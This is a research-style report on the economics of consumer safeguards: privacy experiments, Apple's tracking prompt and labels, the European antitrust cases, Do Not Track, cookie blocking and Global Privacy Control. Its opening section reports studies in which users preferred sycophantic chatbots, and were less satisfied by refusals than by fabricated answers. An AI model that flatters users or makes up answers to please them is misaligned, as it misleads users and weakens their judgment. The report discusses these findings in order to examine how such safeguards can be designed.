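Besides protecting privacy, a chatbot maker can add a safeguard against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), truthfulness is among the traits people most often say they want from AI. But in an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who picked it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Still, 45% preferred one of the less flattering systems, so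 a company that reduced sycophancy would not necessarily lose most of its users.

Refusals are unpopular too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied when a chatbot declined to answer than when it made something up. Users who don't notice that an answer is false will like it better than no answer. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction across all responses stayed slightly lower than among people who saw no refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. A company may therefore be able to make users dislike a safeguard less by designing it better.

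The evidence on AI is limited. Only the experiment by Erlei and colleagues measured what people would pay with money at stake, and its AI system was an invented shopping assistant. The refusal experiments measured satisfaction, not whether people would leave for a rival. None of the experiments covered children's apps, where a parent often chooses the product but the child is at risk.

### Protection for other people

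The shopping experiments and the two that priced privacy in AI services tested safeguards that protect the buyer. A stalking alert mostly protects someone who did not buy the tracker, so demand for it depends on how much buyers care about other people. Even the modest premiums in Pittsburgh probably overstate what people would pay for such an alert.

Athey and colleagues came closest to testing concern for others. They asked the MIT students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The students would see these friends again, and buyers may care less about a stranger. But an email address is far less sensitive than a stalking victim's location, and the students were not choosing between a safe product and a dangerous one. A more direct test would offer people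 with no reason to fear being stalked a choice between two trackers that differ only in price and the alert.

According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act for others' benefit, but they trusted it more. A company that made its chatbot less flattering could therefore lose users, while much of the benefit went to users' friends and families.

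### Small stakes and rivals that cannot respond

A difference of 50 cents or a euro is small compared with what people can lose by leaving an online service. Someone who switches AI assistants may lose saved conversations and preferences, and someone who leaves a social network may lose contact with friends. Even in the ticket experiment, where switching was easy, 93% of those who bought a second ticket went back to the same seller. Fewer customers could therefore leave an established service than one-off purchases suggest, both when the company adds a safeguard and when a rival advertises a better one.

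The DVD buyers and the wallet users were students, who may be unusually sensitive to a small discount and have little income to disclose. The Pittsburgh sample was broader but excluded the people least worried about privacy, so it probably overstates demand for privacy among shoppers in general.

The sellers in these experiments also could not react, because the researchers fixed their prices and data demands in advance. A real competitor could copy a popular safeguard or undercut the company that introduced it. By Zou's estimates, an AI company that trains on its users' conversations could offset a rival's promise not to do so by charging about $3 a month less. Whether it would cut its price or make the same promise depends on its costs, which experiments on buyers do not measure.

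## Market data on Apple's privacy labels and tracking prompt

Apple introduced two privacy safeguards in a real market, where companies could react to them. In December 2020, it began requiring app developers to publish labels listing the data their apps collect. In April 2021, it began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most popular apps also exist for Android, Google's phone operating system, which had neither safeguard at the time, so researchers could treat the launches as natural experiments and compare the same app on both kinds of phone.

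### How the labels and the prompt work

Apple modelled its labels on the nutrition facts on food packaging. Developers sort the data an app collects into three groups: data used to track the user across other companies' services, data linked to the user, and data not linked to the user. A delivery app might list home addresses in the second group and crash reports in the third. The label appears on the app's store page below the ratings and reviews, and people have to tap it to see what each kind of data is for. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, collected the labels of 6,344 popular apps and found that 60% declared tracking.

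The prompt, which Apple calls App Tracking Transparency, controls access to the advertising identifier, a random code unique to each device. Suppose someone sees an advert for running shoes on Instagram and later buys the shoes in the shop's app. If both apps can read the phone's identifier, the shop can report the sale to Meta, which owns Instagram, and Meta can match it to the advert. Meta then knows the advert worked and can show it to similar people. If the buyer has refused tracking, the apps get only a row of zeros and Meta cannot match the sale this way.

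Apple also closed some obvious ways around the prompt. According to *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026), developers need the same permission to track people by a scrambled version of their email address. Apple bans fingerprinting (recognising a phone by its particular combination of settings) whether or not the user agrees to tracking. Apps may not reward people for agreeing or withhold features from those who refuse, and users can refuse every app at once with a switch in the phone's settings.

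People who refuse tracking still see adverts, and an app can choose these based on what they do inside it. Apple also gives advertisers a tool that confirms when an advert led to an app installation without revealing whose phone it was, although its reports arrive late and contain little detail.

The biggest change was to the default, because apps now had to ask before tracking people. Apple had offered an opt-out from ad tracking since 2012, but few people used it. After the change, the share of American iPhone users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%, according to an estimate that Rijo cites. Early reports put the share of people who agreed to tracking at 11–15%. PPC Land (2026), an advertising news site, reports figures from the measurement company Adjust that put the average at 38% by the first quarter of 2026. The early and later figures come from different sources,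 so the actual rise may be smaller.

### Google copied the labels but not the prompt

Google is Apple's only major rival in phone operating systems, so its response is the main test of whether either safeguard became an industry norm. Google copied the labels with its Data safety section, where developers declare what their apps collect. Bian and colleagues date that section to July 2022, 19 months after Apple's labels.

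Google has shipped no equivalent of the prompt. Android phones have their own advertising identifier, which apps can use to track users who haven't deleted it in the settings.

In February 2022 Google announced a different approach, the Android Privacy Sandbox, which extended ideas from its plan to remove tracking cookies from Chrome. The phone itself would work out its owner's interests, help choose adverts and report sales without identifying individual buyers, so advertisers would have less need for an identifier. Google promised to keep the existing identifier for at least two years while it built the new system. In October 2025, with the identifier still in use, Google cited low adoption and retired most of the Sandbox technologies, including the Android tools for choosing and measuring adverts.

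These decisions fit the economic models. Labels cost Google little, while a prompt would have threatened the advertising that brings in most of its revenue. Apple earns most of its money from devices and services, so it had less to lose. Google may also have worried about competition law. Because it sells so many adverts, restricting other companies' tracking could have led to accusations that it was favouring itself. Both explanations are inferences from Google's business, not from its own account of the decision.

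### Downloads after the labels

Bian and colleagues matched the iPhone and Android versions of 7,692 popular American apps and followed their weekly downloads from January 2020 to August 2021. Labels appeared on different dates because developers only had to publish one with their next update. After an app's label appeared, downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14% relative to the Android version, and revenue from subscriptions and in-app purchases fell by 15%. When the analysis also included apps that never published a label, the fall in downloads was about 12%.

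Privacy seems to have been at least part of the reason downloads fell. They fell 2.2 times as much for apps that declared tracking as for apps that declared none, where the change was not statistically significant. The fall also depended on whether people had alternatives. It was 5.9 percentage points smaller among apps in the top tenth of their category by market share than among the rest. A label may therefore put little pressure on a dominant social network, even if it hurts a puzzle game with many similar competitors.

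The 14% figure probably includes some of the prompt's effect. The data run four months past the prompt's launch, and the two safeguards affected many of the same apps. An app that tracked people might have relied on targeted adverts to attract new users, and those adverts became less effective on iPhones after April 2021. But the labels probably had an effect of their own, although its size is uncertain. Hundreds of developers a day published labels in the second half of December 2020, months before the prompt, and the iPhone share of an app's downloads dropped suddenly when its label appeared.

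Developers could also choose when to publish their labels. Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found that developers whose apps collected more intrusive data timed their updates strategically, which could bias a comparison of downloads before and after the label. When Bian and colleagues left out apps that published unusually late, their result barely changed. They also ran the analysis with false label dates from earlier years and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the season or an ordinary update caused the fall in downloads.

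Reactions varied between countries, and the differences are hard to explain. Downloads of the apps that collected the most data fell by about 20% in the United States and Canada and by 12% in Britain, but Bian and colleagues found no strong reaction in Germany, France, Italy, South Korea or Russia. They suggest that people with strong legal protection worry less about labels. Yet among the 1,284 apps available in all ten countries they studied, French users reacted most strongly, so the ranking of countries evidently depends on which apps are in the sample.

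In that smaller sample, downloads of apps that collected little data rose after the labels appeared. People may have switched to them from more intrusive apps, which would reward careful companies. However, the estimates are less certain because there were fewer apps.

Customers' reactions apparently persuaded few developers to collect less data, at least according to the labels. Between 1% and 2.6% of apps changed their labels in each quarter after the policy began, and some of those changes reported additional data collection.

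### Labels that do not match the apps

Grossman and Milgrom's argument that sellers will reveal their quality depends on sellers being unable to lie. App privacy labels do not meet this condition because developers fill them in themselves and customers cannot see where their data goes.

*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 apps from Apple's British store from before and after the new rules. About 22% of the newer versions were labelled as collecting no data. Yet about 80% of these contained at least one tracking library, which is ready-made code from a company that collects data, and 69% contacted a known tracking service as soon as they opened. The 69% figure is better evidence of false labels, since an app may contain code that it never runs, though some of this traffic may have fallen under exemptions in Apple's rules.

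The same study found that apps lost access to the advertising identifier when users refused tracking. But a few apps got around this by sending details of the phone to a company's servers, which used them to create a replacement identifier. Apple banned this, so the prompt's protection depended partly on how well Apple enforced its rules.

Google's labels have similar problems. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared the Data safety labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' own privacy policies. It found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them and gave 16 labels its lowest grade. The comparison doesn't show what data an app actually sends, so a label and a policy that contained the same false claim could pass.

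Economists have also compared what apps on both platforms disclose with what they do. In a sample of 852 apps across 19 countries, about 40% did not follow their own disclosures about sending device identifiers for advertising. Apps serving Apple users were more likely to comply than those serving Google users. Apps that did not comply earned at least 10% more from advertising than they would have if they had complied.

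Each audit defines an error differently, so their percentages do not reliably rank Apple and Google. The audits do suggest that labels can put honest developers at a disadvantage, because developers who disclose tracking may lose downloads, while those who hide it keep both their downloads and the advertising revenue.

### What the prompt cost advertisers

Meta's adverts relied heavily on data from outside its own apps, such as a sale of running shoes. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) measured what this data was worth in a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They estimate that losing it would raise the median cost of winning one additional customer by 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, and that small advertisers would suffer most. At those prices, a shop that spent $10,000 on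 adverts would win about 200 customers instead of 262.

One member of Wernerfelt's four-person research team worked at Meta, which had publicly criticised Apple's prompt. Random assignment makes the study's comparison fairly trustworthy, but it does not directly measure what happened after April 2021, when not everyone refused tracking and Meta and its advertisers could adapt. Meta adapted partly by replacing missing sales records with statistical estimates.

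Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, studied what happened after Apple introduced its tracking prompt, using data on the websites of 1,801 online businesses and the campaigns of 2,442 advertisers. They first compared two kinds of Meta campaign run by the same advertisers. Some sought people likely to buy something on the advertiser's site, which required data from outside Meta. Others sought people likely to click on an advert, which Meta could observe itself. Click-through rates fell by 37% for the campaigns that needed outside data, relative to the others.

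*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* compares businesses that depended heavily on Meta with businesses that depended on it less, following both for 18 months after the launch. The published version estimates that revenue fell by 8% to 40%, depending on the method, with smaller firms bearing most of the loss. In the 2024 draft, the losses came mainly from winning fewer new customers rather than losing existing ones.

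These percentages measure the gap between two groups of businesses, and the economy as a whole may have lost much less. Suppose two shops each sell 100 pairs of shoes a month, and the prompt leads ten customers to switch from the shop that relies on Meta to the one that doesn't. The first now sells 90 pairs and the second 110, so the first has lost 18% relative to the second, although total sales haven't changed. The two groups' sales may also have been following different trends already. For example, shops that grew quickly through Meta adverts during the pandemic lockdowns might have slowed in 2021 anyway.

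Some advertisers moved spending from Meta to Google, whose share of their advertising rose by about five percentage points, according to the draft. Google had not copied Apple's prompt, and it gained business because of it. This resembles diversion, but the customers who moved were advertisers leaving Meta rather than phone users leaving Apple.

In February 2022, Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that the company estimated Apple's changes would reduce its revenue by about $10 billion that year, equal to between 8% and 9% of its 2021 revenue. Meta's revenue fell 1% in 2022, to about $117 billion, then grew 16% in 2023, to about $135 billion.

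Neither the estimate nor the recovery shows how much the prompt cost Meta. The estimate came from a company that opposed the prompt, and in 2022 Meta also faced a weak advertising market and stronger competition from TikTok. The recovery shows that Meta could grow despite the prompt, but Meta might have grown faster without it.

### Whether developers left or started charging

If adverts on iPhones earned less, developers might have abandoned free apps or started charging for them. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2024), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, tested for wider harm using data on every app in Apple's and Google's stores during the eighteen months around the prompt's launch, with Google's store as the comparison group.

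An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem* (2023), examined whether developers created fewer apps, updated them less or withdrew them. It concluded that developers stayed in the market and adapted, partly by changing the tools they used to make money. Eighteen months is a short period, though, and the number of apps is a poor measure of their quality. A developer might keep an old game in the store but cancel plans for a better one.

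The economist Reinhold Kesler followed 580,000 apps for four years after the prompt. PPC Land reports that the expected shift towards paid apps did not happen. The prompt raised the probability that an app charged an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points relative to apps in Google's store, or about seven apps in every 10,000. Kesler also found that data collection increased. Developers may have replaced some outside data with data from their own apps, which would mean the prompt shifted some collection to those apps instead of ending it.

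### Whether Apple lost or gained

Bian and colleagues report that the market shares of iPhones and Android phones remained stable during their study, which counts against any large movement of customers from Apple to Android. Some people may still have chosen a phone because of privacy, since a small effect could disappear in national figures and changing phones is expensive.

The labels may have cost Apple some commission, because it takes a cut of many payments that users make in apps, and these payments fell by 15% relative to Android. The prompt, by contrast, could increase Apple's revenue if advertisers moved their budgets to Apple's own adverts. Apple could also gain if developers turned from adverts to user payments, since it generally receives no share of other companies' in-app advertising revenue.

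The Italian competition authority concluded that Apple did benefit, finding that its store earned more from commissions and its advertising business grew, according to PPC Land. Apple disputes how much of this growth came from the prompt. In a report commissioned by Apple, Kinshuk Jerath of Columbia Business School called claims of a multibillion-dollar shift "speculative", according to iPhoneWalle's *Apple-Commissioned Report Says App Tracking Transparency Hasn't Significantly Benefitted Company* (2022). Jerath pointed out that Apple's search adverts were a small part of the market and had been growing before the prompt.

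Jerath's second point is reasonable even though Apple paid for the report. Growth after a launch does not show that the launch caused it, and Kesler's results make a large shift to upfront prices unlikely. Those results do not show how much developers gained from in-app purchases, which could matter more for Apple's commissions. Apple probably gained something from the prompt, but no one has established how much.

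The prompt is weak evidence that a company can afford its own safeguards, because Meta, small shops and app publishers bore much of the cost. Apple could impose the safeguard on them because it was a gatekeeper. In that respect the prompt resembles a strategy of raising rivals' costs, whether or not Apple intended it.

### The European cases

Apple also sells personalised adverts in its App Store, News and Stocks apps. This led to complaints of self-preferencing, where a gatekeeper gives its own services easier terms than it gives competitors. Apple did not ask users' permission for these adverts until September 2021, when it introduced a separate prompt that asks about "personalised ads" rather than tracking. Apple justifies this by saying that its adverts use only data from its own services and never the advertising identifier.

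Authorities in France, Italy and Germany have completed cases against the prompt, while those in Poland and Romania opened their own.

| Case | Main objections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France, March 2025 | People who want to accept tracking must agree twice, while Apple asks once for its own adverts | Fine of €150 million |
| Italy, December 2025 | Developers must ask twice for the same permission | Fine of €98.6 million and an order to end the practice |
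| Germany, August 2026 | The two prompts steer people in opposite directions, and other companies' apps may have to ask repeatedly | No fine, but binding commitments for seven years |

All three authorities accepted that Apple may protect privacy beyond the legal minimum. In *Targeted advertising*, France's Autorité de la concurrence found no problem with the prompt's goal but ruled that Apple's way of pursuing it was neither necessary nor proportionate. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) likewise concluded that Apple could have provided the same protection with a single request.

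Publishers had to ask users for consent twice because European law already required consent for many uses of personal data, and Apple's prompt did not include all the information the law demands. Publishers therefore had to show their own consent form too. Users could refuse tracking once, but had to agree on both screens to allow it. France's data protection authority advised that small changes would let one prompt serve both purposes without weakening users' protection.

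The French authority also found that the prompt did particular financial harm to small publishers, which had little data of their own, while large companies such as Meta could still learn a lot from activity inside their own services. According to the University of Hamburg's *New insights into data protection and e-commerce*, the authority used the study by Aridor and colleagues to reject Apple's argument that advertisers had suffered no harm.

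The German case focused more on how Apple treated its own services. In its preliminary assessment, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's competition authority, counted up to four consecutive consent screens for other companies' apps and at most two for Apple's. It also objected that Apple's definition of tracking covered only data from different companies, so Apple could combine data from its store, user accounts and devices without meeting the conditions it set for others.

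The two prompts were also designed differently. The one for other companies' apps had a warning hand symbol and the word "track". In *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (2026), the software developer Michael Tsai quotes the writer Nick Heer, who observed that Apple put the refusal button at the top of this prompt but at the bottom of its own. These choices make the low consent rates harder to interpret. Many people clearly did not want companies to track them, but some might have agreed if the prompt had looked like Apple's own.

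The German commitments require Apple to remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", and to make the wording and button order of the two prompts more similar. PPC Land reports that publishers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of one or two sentences. They may also combine Apple's prompt with the consent form that the law requires. An independent trustee will monitor Apple's compliance. Andreas Mundt, who heads the Bundeskartellamt, said the aim was a free choice rather than the highest possible rate of consent.

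ZAW, the German advertising federation, argues in *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026) that a gatekeeper should not be able to add its own restrictions to those in the law at the expense of companies that depend on it. The Bundeskartellamt did not accept this objection to Apple making such rules at all. German data protection authorities viewed the prompt favourably, although they did not consider it legally necessary.

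ZAW also describes the decision as a finding that Apple broke the law, but PPC Land reports that the case ended without one. The authority's press release, quoted in Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT*, refers only to a preliminary assessment. The difference matters to publishers that hope to sue Apple for damages.

Apple rejected the criticism in each case. It said it would appeal the Italian fine (Ferrari and Hirst, 2025, *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules*). After the German decision, it defended the existing prompt as an "effective way to keep users in control of their data" (Reuters, *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*). Apple said it had agreed to the changes at the authority's request and could now continue to offer the prompt in Europe.

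In October 2025 Apple warned that lobbying might force it to withdraw its tracking prompt from the European Union, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025). Apple had an interest in making this threat while regulators were still deciding, and it eventually chose to redesign the prompt instead.

Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, reports that Apple will make the redesigned prompt compulsory in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania from iOS 27.2. Developers elsewhere in the EU can choose to use it. The button "Ask App Not to Track" becomes "Reject", and apps anywhere in the EU may ask again a year after the last answer, unless the user has switched off all such requests. Mobile Dev Memo expects noticeably more people to agree to tracking as a result.

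The redesign should be a useful natural experiment, because researchers could compare consent rates in the five countries with rates where developers keep the old prompt. They would need to separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of asking again, since some people may agree the second time just to stop being asked.

The European decisions bind only Apple, so they do not require Google or any other rival to add a tracking prompt. Android apps in the same countries must still obtain whatever consent data protection law requires.

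## Tracking controls in web browsers

Unlike iPhone apps, websites don't need anyone's approval to reach users. A browser maker that wants to limit tracking must therefore either ask websites to stop or have the browser withhold the information they use for tracking.

Much of that information comes from cookies, small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser and gets back on the next visit. A first-party cookie comes from the site the user is visiting and might store what is in a shopping basket. A third-party cookie comes from another company whose content, often an advert, appears on the page. Suppose a news site and a shoe shop both carry adverts from the same advertising company. On the news site, the company gives the browser a cookie containing the number 4817. When the shoe shop's page loads, the browser sends 4817 back to the company, which now knows that someone who reads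 that news site is also looking at shoes.

A browser signal is a line of text that the browser adds to its requests to state the user's preference. It does not block anything, and the browser can send a tracking cookie in the same request.

### Do Not Track

Mozilla's Firefox was the first major browser to offer the Do Not Track signal, "DNT: 1", in early 2011. Microsoft and Apple followed within months, and Google in November 2012. By 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal, according to *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web.

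Do Not Track became an industry norm in under two years, judged by the number of rivals that copied it. But the setting cost browser makers very little. Websites and advertising companies would bear any lost revenue, and the protection worked only if they chose to obey the setting.

The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of American media and marketing trade associations, promised at a White House event in February 2012 that its members would honour the Do Not Track signal. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*, DAA officials said the promise did not cover signals that were on by default.

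On 31 May, Microsoft, itself a DAA member, announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Next TV's *Advertiers Concerned Over Explorer Default Do-Not-Track* reported that Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Brendon Lynch, hoped many people would then consciously choose to share information in return for personalised adverts. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group that helped found the DAA, called the decision "a step backwards in consumer choice" in *Do Not Track” Set to “On” By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (2012).

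The default greatly increased what the advertisers' promise might cost them. Suppose one in ten users turns on a privacy setting that is off by default, and a third of all users have Internet Explorer. If every browser leaves the setting off, 10% of users send the signal. If Internet Explorer turns it on by default and none of its users change it, 40% do.

In October 2012 the DAA said it would not require companies to honour the automatic signal, because it represented the browser maker's choice and not the user's. Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track* adds that the bodies policing the DAA's rules would not penalise companies for ignoring it. Websites could not distinguish Internet Explorer users who wanted the signal from those who had never opened the settings, so a company that ignored the default also ignored people who had chosen not to be tracked.

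The DAA left the W3C's Do Not Track talks in September 2013, shortly after the W3C group's co-chair, Peter Swire, stepped down. Swire was among those who doubted that the W3C could succeed, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. The W3C group carried on until January 2019. Its final document, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, says that too few companies had deployed the standard to justify taking it further. Apple removed the Do Not Track signal from Safari the following month. By then the signal was arguably a small privacy risk, since an unusual setting helps trackers recognise a browser.

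### Whether Microsoft's default ended a fragile agreement

The case against Microsoft rests on the order of events. Advertisers had made a conditional public promise, Microsoft broke the condition, and within five months the advertisers had excused their members from honouring Microsoft's signal. AdExchanger's *Do-Not-Track On by Default?* called the dispute "a game of chicken".

But the default explains only why advertisers ignored Internet Explorer's signal. Firefox and Safari users had to switch Do Not Track on themselves, so their signals met the DAA's condition, and the DAA said its programme still honoured signals that users had chosen. Companies could have obeyed those signals and ignored Microsoft's. A few, such as Twitter and Pinterest, promised to honour Do Not Track, but most did not.

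Privacy advocates and advertisers also disagreed about what obeying a Do Not Track request meant. Many advocates wanted companies to stop collecting data about people's browsing, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research, even if they stopped using it to target adverts. *The End of Do Not Track*, written as the talks were failing, reported "almost no common ground". When the group polled its members in 2013, some advertisers and some privacy advocates wanted to end the talks, but Microsoft wanted to continue.

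In April 2015 Microsoft announced that its future browsers would no longer send the Do Not Track signal by default. If the default had been the main obstacle to adoption, adoption should have increased afterwards, but the W3C still found too little of it almost four years later. This is only partial evidence that the default was not the main obstacle, because advertisers had already left the talks and may no longer have trusted browser makers to keep an agreement.

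Microsoft probably sped up the collapse and gave advertisers a respectable reason to leave. Without the default, the most likely result was a narrow deal that reduced targeted adverts for the minority who opted out but left most data collection unchanged. Even that deal would have depended on companies giving up revenue voluntarily.

### Safari, Firefox and Chrome

Browser makers can block third-party cookies without advertisers' consent. In September 2017, Apple introduced Intelligent Tracking Prevention in Safari, which identified likely trackers by their behaviour and restricted their cookies. Advertising trade groups asked Apple to reconsider, but it went ahead. In March 2020, Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default. Mozilla began blocking third-party cookies from a list of known trackers for all Firefox users in September 2019.

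Google promised in January 2020 to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. Unlike Apple and Mozilla, it planned to build replacement advertising tools first, under the name Privacy Sandbox. It postponed the removal to 2023, then 2024, then 2025.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had meanwhile begun investigating whether the plan would harm Google's competitors. Publishers and advertising companies that compete with Google rely on third-party cookies to recognise people from one site to the next (CMA, 2025). The CMA feared that Google would take this ability away from them while keeping it for itself. It also worried that moving advertising functions into Chrome would let Google favour its own services, and that Chrome users would lack a real choice about how Google used their data.

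In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google instead of forbidding the removal of the cookies. Google agreed to consult other companies, not to design the new tools to favour its own advertising business, and to limit how that business used data once the cookies were gone. The CMA was to oversee the tools' design and introduction (CMA, 2022).

| Date | Google's decision |
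|---|---|
| January 2020 | Remove third-party cookies within two years |
| July 2024 | Keep them, but ask each Chrome user whether to restrict them |
| April 2025 | Keep them and drop the planned prompt |
| October 2025 | Retire most of the replacement tools |

The CMA released Google from its commitments in October 2025 because Google was keeping third-party cookies in Chrome. All fifteen companies and associations that answered the CMA's consultation had opposed the release, several because they feared Google would reverse its decision again.

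MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments* reported that Movement for an Open Web, which brought the original complaint, called the outcome a victory. AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month* reported that Britain's privacy regulator was unhappy with Google's decision to keep the cookies. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, was therefore slowing a safeguard that the privacy regulator wanted.

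The CMA's scrutiny made the removal slower and harder, but it was not the only obstacle. The replacement tools performed poorly, and fewer than 20% of sites had adopted the main tool for showing adverts based on people's earlier browsing. Five days before the April 2025 announcement, an American court ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market. The ruling made it legally riskier for Google to take a tool away from its competitors, though Google did not give it as a reason.

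### What publishers lost and whether users moved

Estimates of what cookies are worth to publishers vary widely. In 2019 Google disabled third-party cookies for a random sample of visitors to 500 large publishers and reported that revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. The same year, the economists Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied millions of adverts sold by one American media company. They found that having a visitor's cookie raised revenue per advert by about 4%, after accounting for other differences between visitors.

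Both results have weaknesses. Google had a commercial interest in showing that cookies matter, although it chose the visitors at random. Marotta and colleagues were independent of Google, but their data came from a single company, and the visitors they compared differed in more than their cookies.

Google's experiment also probably exaggerates what publishers would lose if cookies disappeared for everyone. Suppose an advertiser has $1,000 to spend and can choose between 99 visitors with cookies and one without. It will avoid the one without. If none of the 100 has a cookie, the advertiser may still spend most of the $1,000 on them, because the open web would offer no better option. But some of the money might move to search engines or social networks, which have plenty of data on their users without third-party cookies.

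In Google's 2024 tests, publishers using its main advertising system lost 34% of their revenue from automatically sold adverts when third-party cookies were unavailable, and 20% when the Privacy Sandbox tools replaced them. The CMA also concluded that revenue with the tools would stay "materially below" revenue with cookies. The tools recovered too little of the loss to win over publishers.

Blocking cookies seems to have had little effect on which browser people use. The measurement company StatCounter put Chrome at a little over half of worldwide page views in 2017 and more than two thirds by late 2025. Over the same period, Firefox fell from about 6% to under 3%, and Safari stayed between roughly 14% and 20%. Google left the safeguard out for years without losing its lead, but these figures don't show that blocking drove users away from other browsers, because Firefox had been shrinking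 for years before 2019 and Safari's share depends heavily on sales of Apple devices.

Few users would have noticed whether their browser blocked third-party cookies, because it mostly looks the same either way. The shopping experiments suggest that people reward privacy more readily when they can see it next to the price.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a signal that is technically very similar to Do Not Track. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests. The specification, *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (Zimmeck, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), came from people at a university, the browser maker Brave, Consumer Reports and The Washington Post. During a W3C review of the signal in 2026, one reviewer asked how it differed from Do Not Track, and another answered that GPC has a law directly attached to it (W3C, *WG New Spec*, 2026).

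A 2018 California law let people tell businesses not to sell their personal information, but only one website at a time. In October 2020, a coalition that included Mozilla, Brave and the search company DuckDuckGo launched Global Privacy Control (GPC) to send that instruction to every site automatically. California has required businesses to obey it since January 2021 (PPC Land, *Explaining GPC*, 2026).

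Several companies then paid penalties. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring GPC. The health publisher Healthline paid $1.55 million in 2025, after investigators opted out of tracking through a banner, a link and GPC but still found 118 advertising cookies. Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026. In November, the vehicle maker Polaris settled for $910,986, partly over ignored browser signals. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*, reports that regulators also saw Polaris's "Decline All" button trigger a Meta tracker.

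These sums are small for large companies. Disney takes in $2.75 million of revenue in about a quarter of an hour.

Compliance is still poor. In March 2026 the auditing firm webXray visited 7,634 popular sites from a Californian internet connection with GPC switched on, and 55% of them set advertising cookies anyway. The share breaking the law may be lower, because a cookie alone doesn't prove that a site sold or shared someone's data. Some large companies do process the signal. Amazon counted about 349.5 million requests in 2025 to opt out of adverts based on activity across different sites, most of them from visits with GPC enabled. One person can make hundreds of these requests, so the total doesn't show how many people opted out.

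GPC restricts the sale and sharing of data between companies but not what a company does with data from its own site. Some academics argue that this favours large platforms. Small publishers made a similar complaint about Apple's prompt. GPC's legal force is uncertain outside the United States. The European Commission proposed making websites obey such signals, but member states' governments dropped the idea from their position in June 2026.

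### California's rule for browsers

Until recently, California required websites to obey the signal but did not require browser makers to offer it (BCLP, *How the California Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) Will Impact*, 2025). Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offered it, but Chrome, Safari and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, did not, so most people needed an extension. In a January 2023 discussion among developers of the open-source code behind Chrome, Chivukula and Yasskin (2023, *Proposal of web facing feature about Sec-GPC implementation*) welcomed help adding GPC to that code but noted that Chrome itself was "still undecided".

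The California Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, requires every browser on phones and computers to include an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 566*, a browser maker that complies is not liable if a website ignores the signal. The governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024.

The makers of the large browsers acted only as the deadline approached. Microsoft began rolling out GPC in Edge in October 2026, according to *Lepiej późno niż wcale?* (Marteklas, 2026). Apple added it to a test version of Safari in November. Heer (2026) found in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control* that it worked but that users had to tick a box in the "Advanced" tab, away from Safari's other privacy settings. The act requires the setting to be easy to find, so Apple may need to move it.

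Google has been developing a Global Privacy Control (GPC) switch for Chrome. Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, reported in August that it would probably appear only where the law requires it. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) had suggested that California's act would help people across the country, but a restricted switch would leave out Chrome users in places without such a law.

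About a dozen American states now require businesses to honour such signals, although published counts differ because some laws are still being phased in. On 4 December 2026, California's privacy agency began formal work on stricter rules. According to CalPrivacy (2026), the rules would name GPC expressly and require businesses to check for the signal before loading tracking technology used to sell or share data. The agency will accept comments until 20 January 2027.

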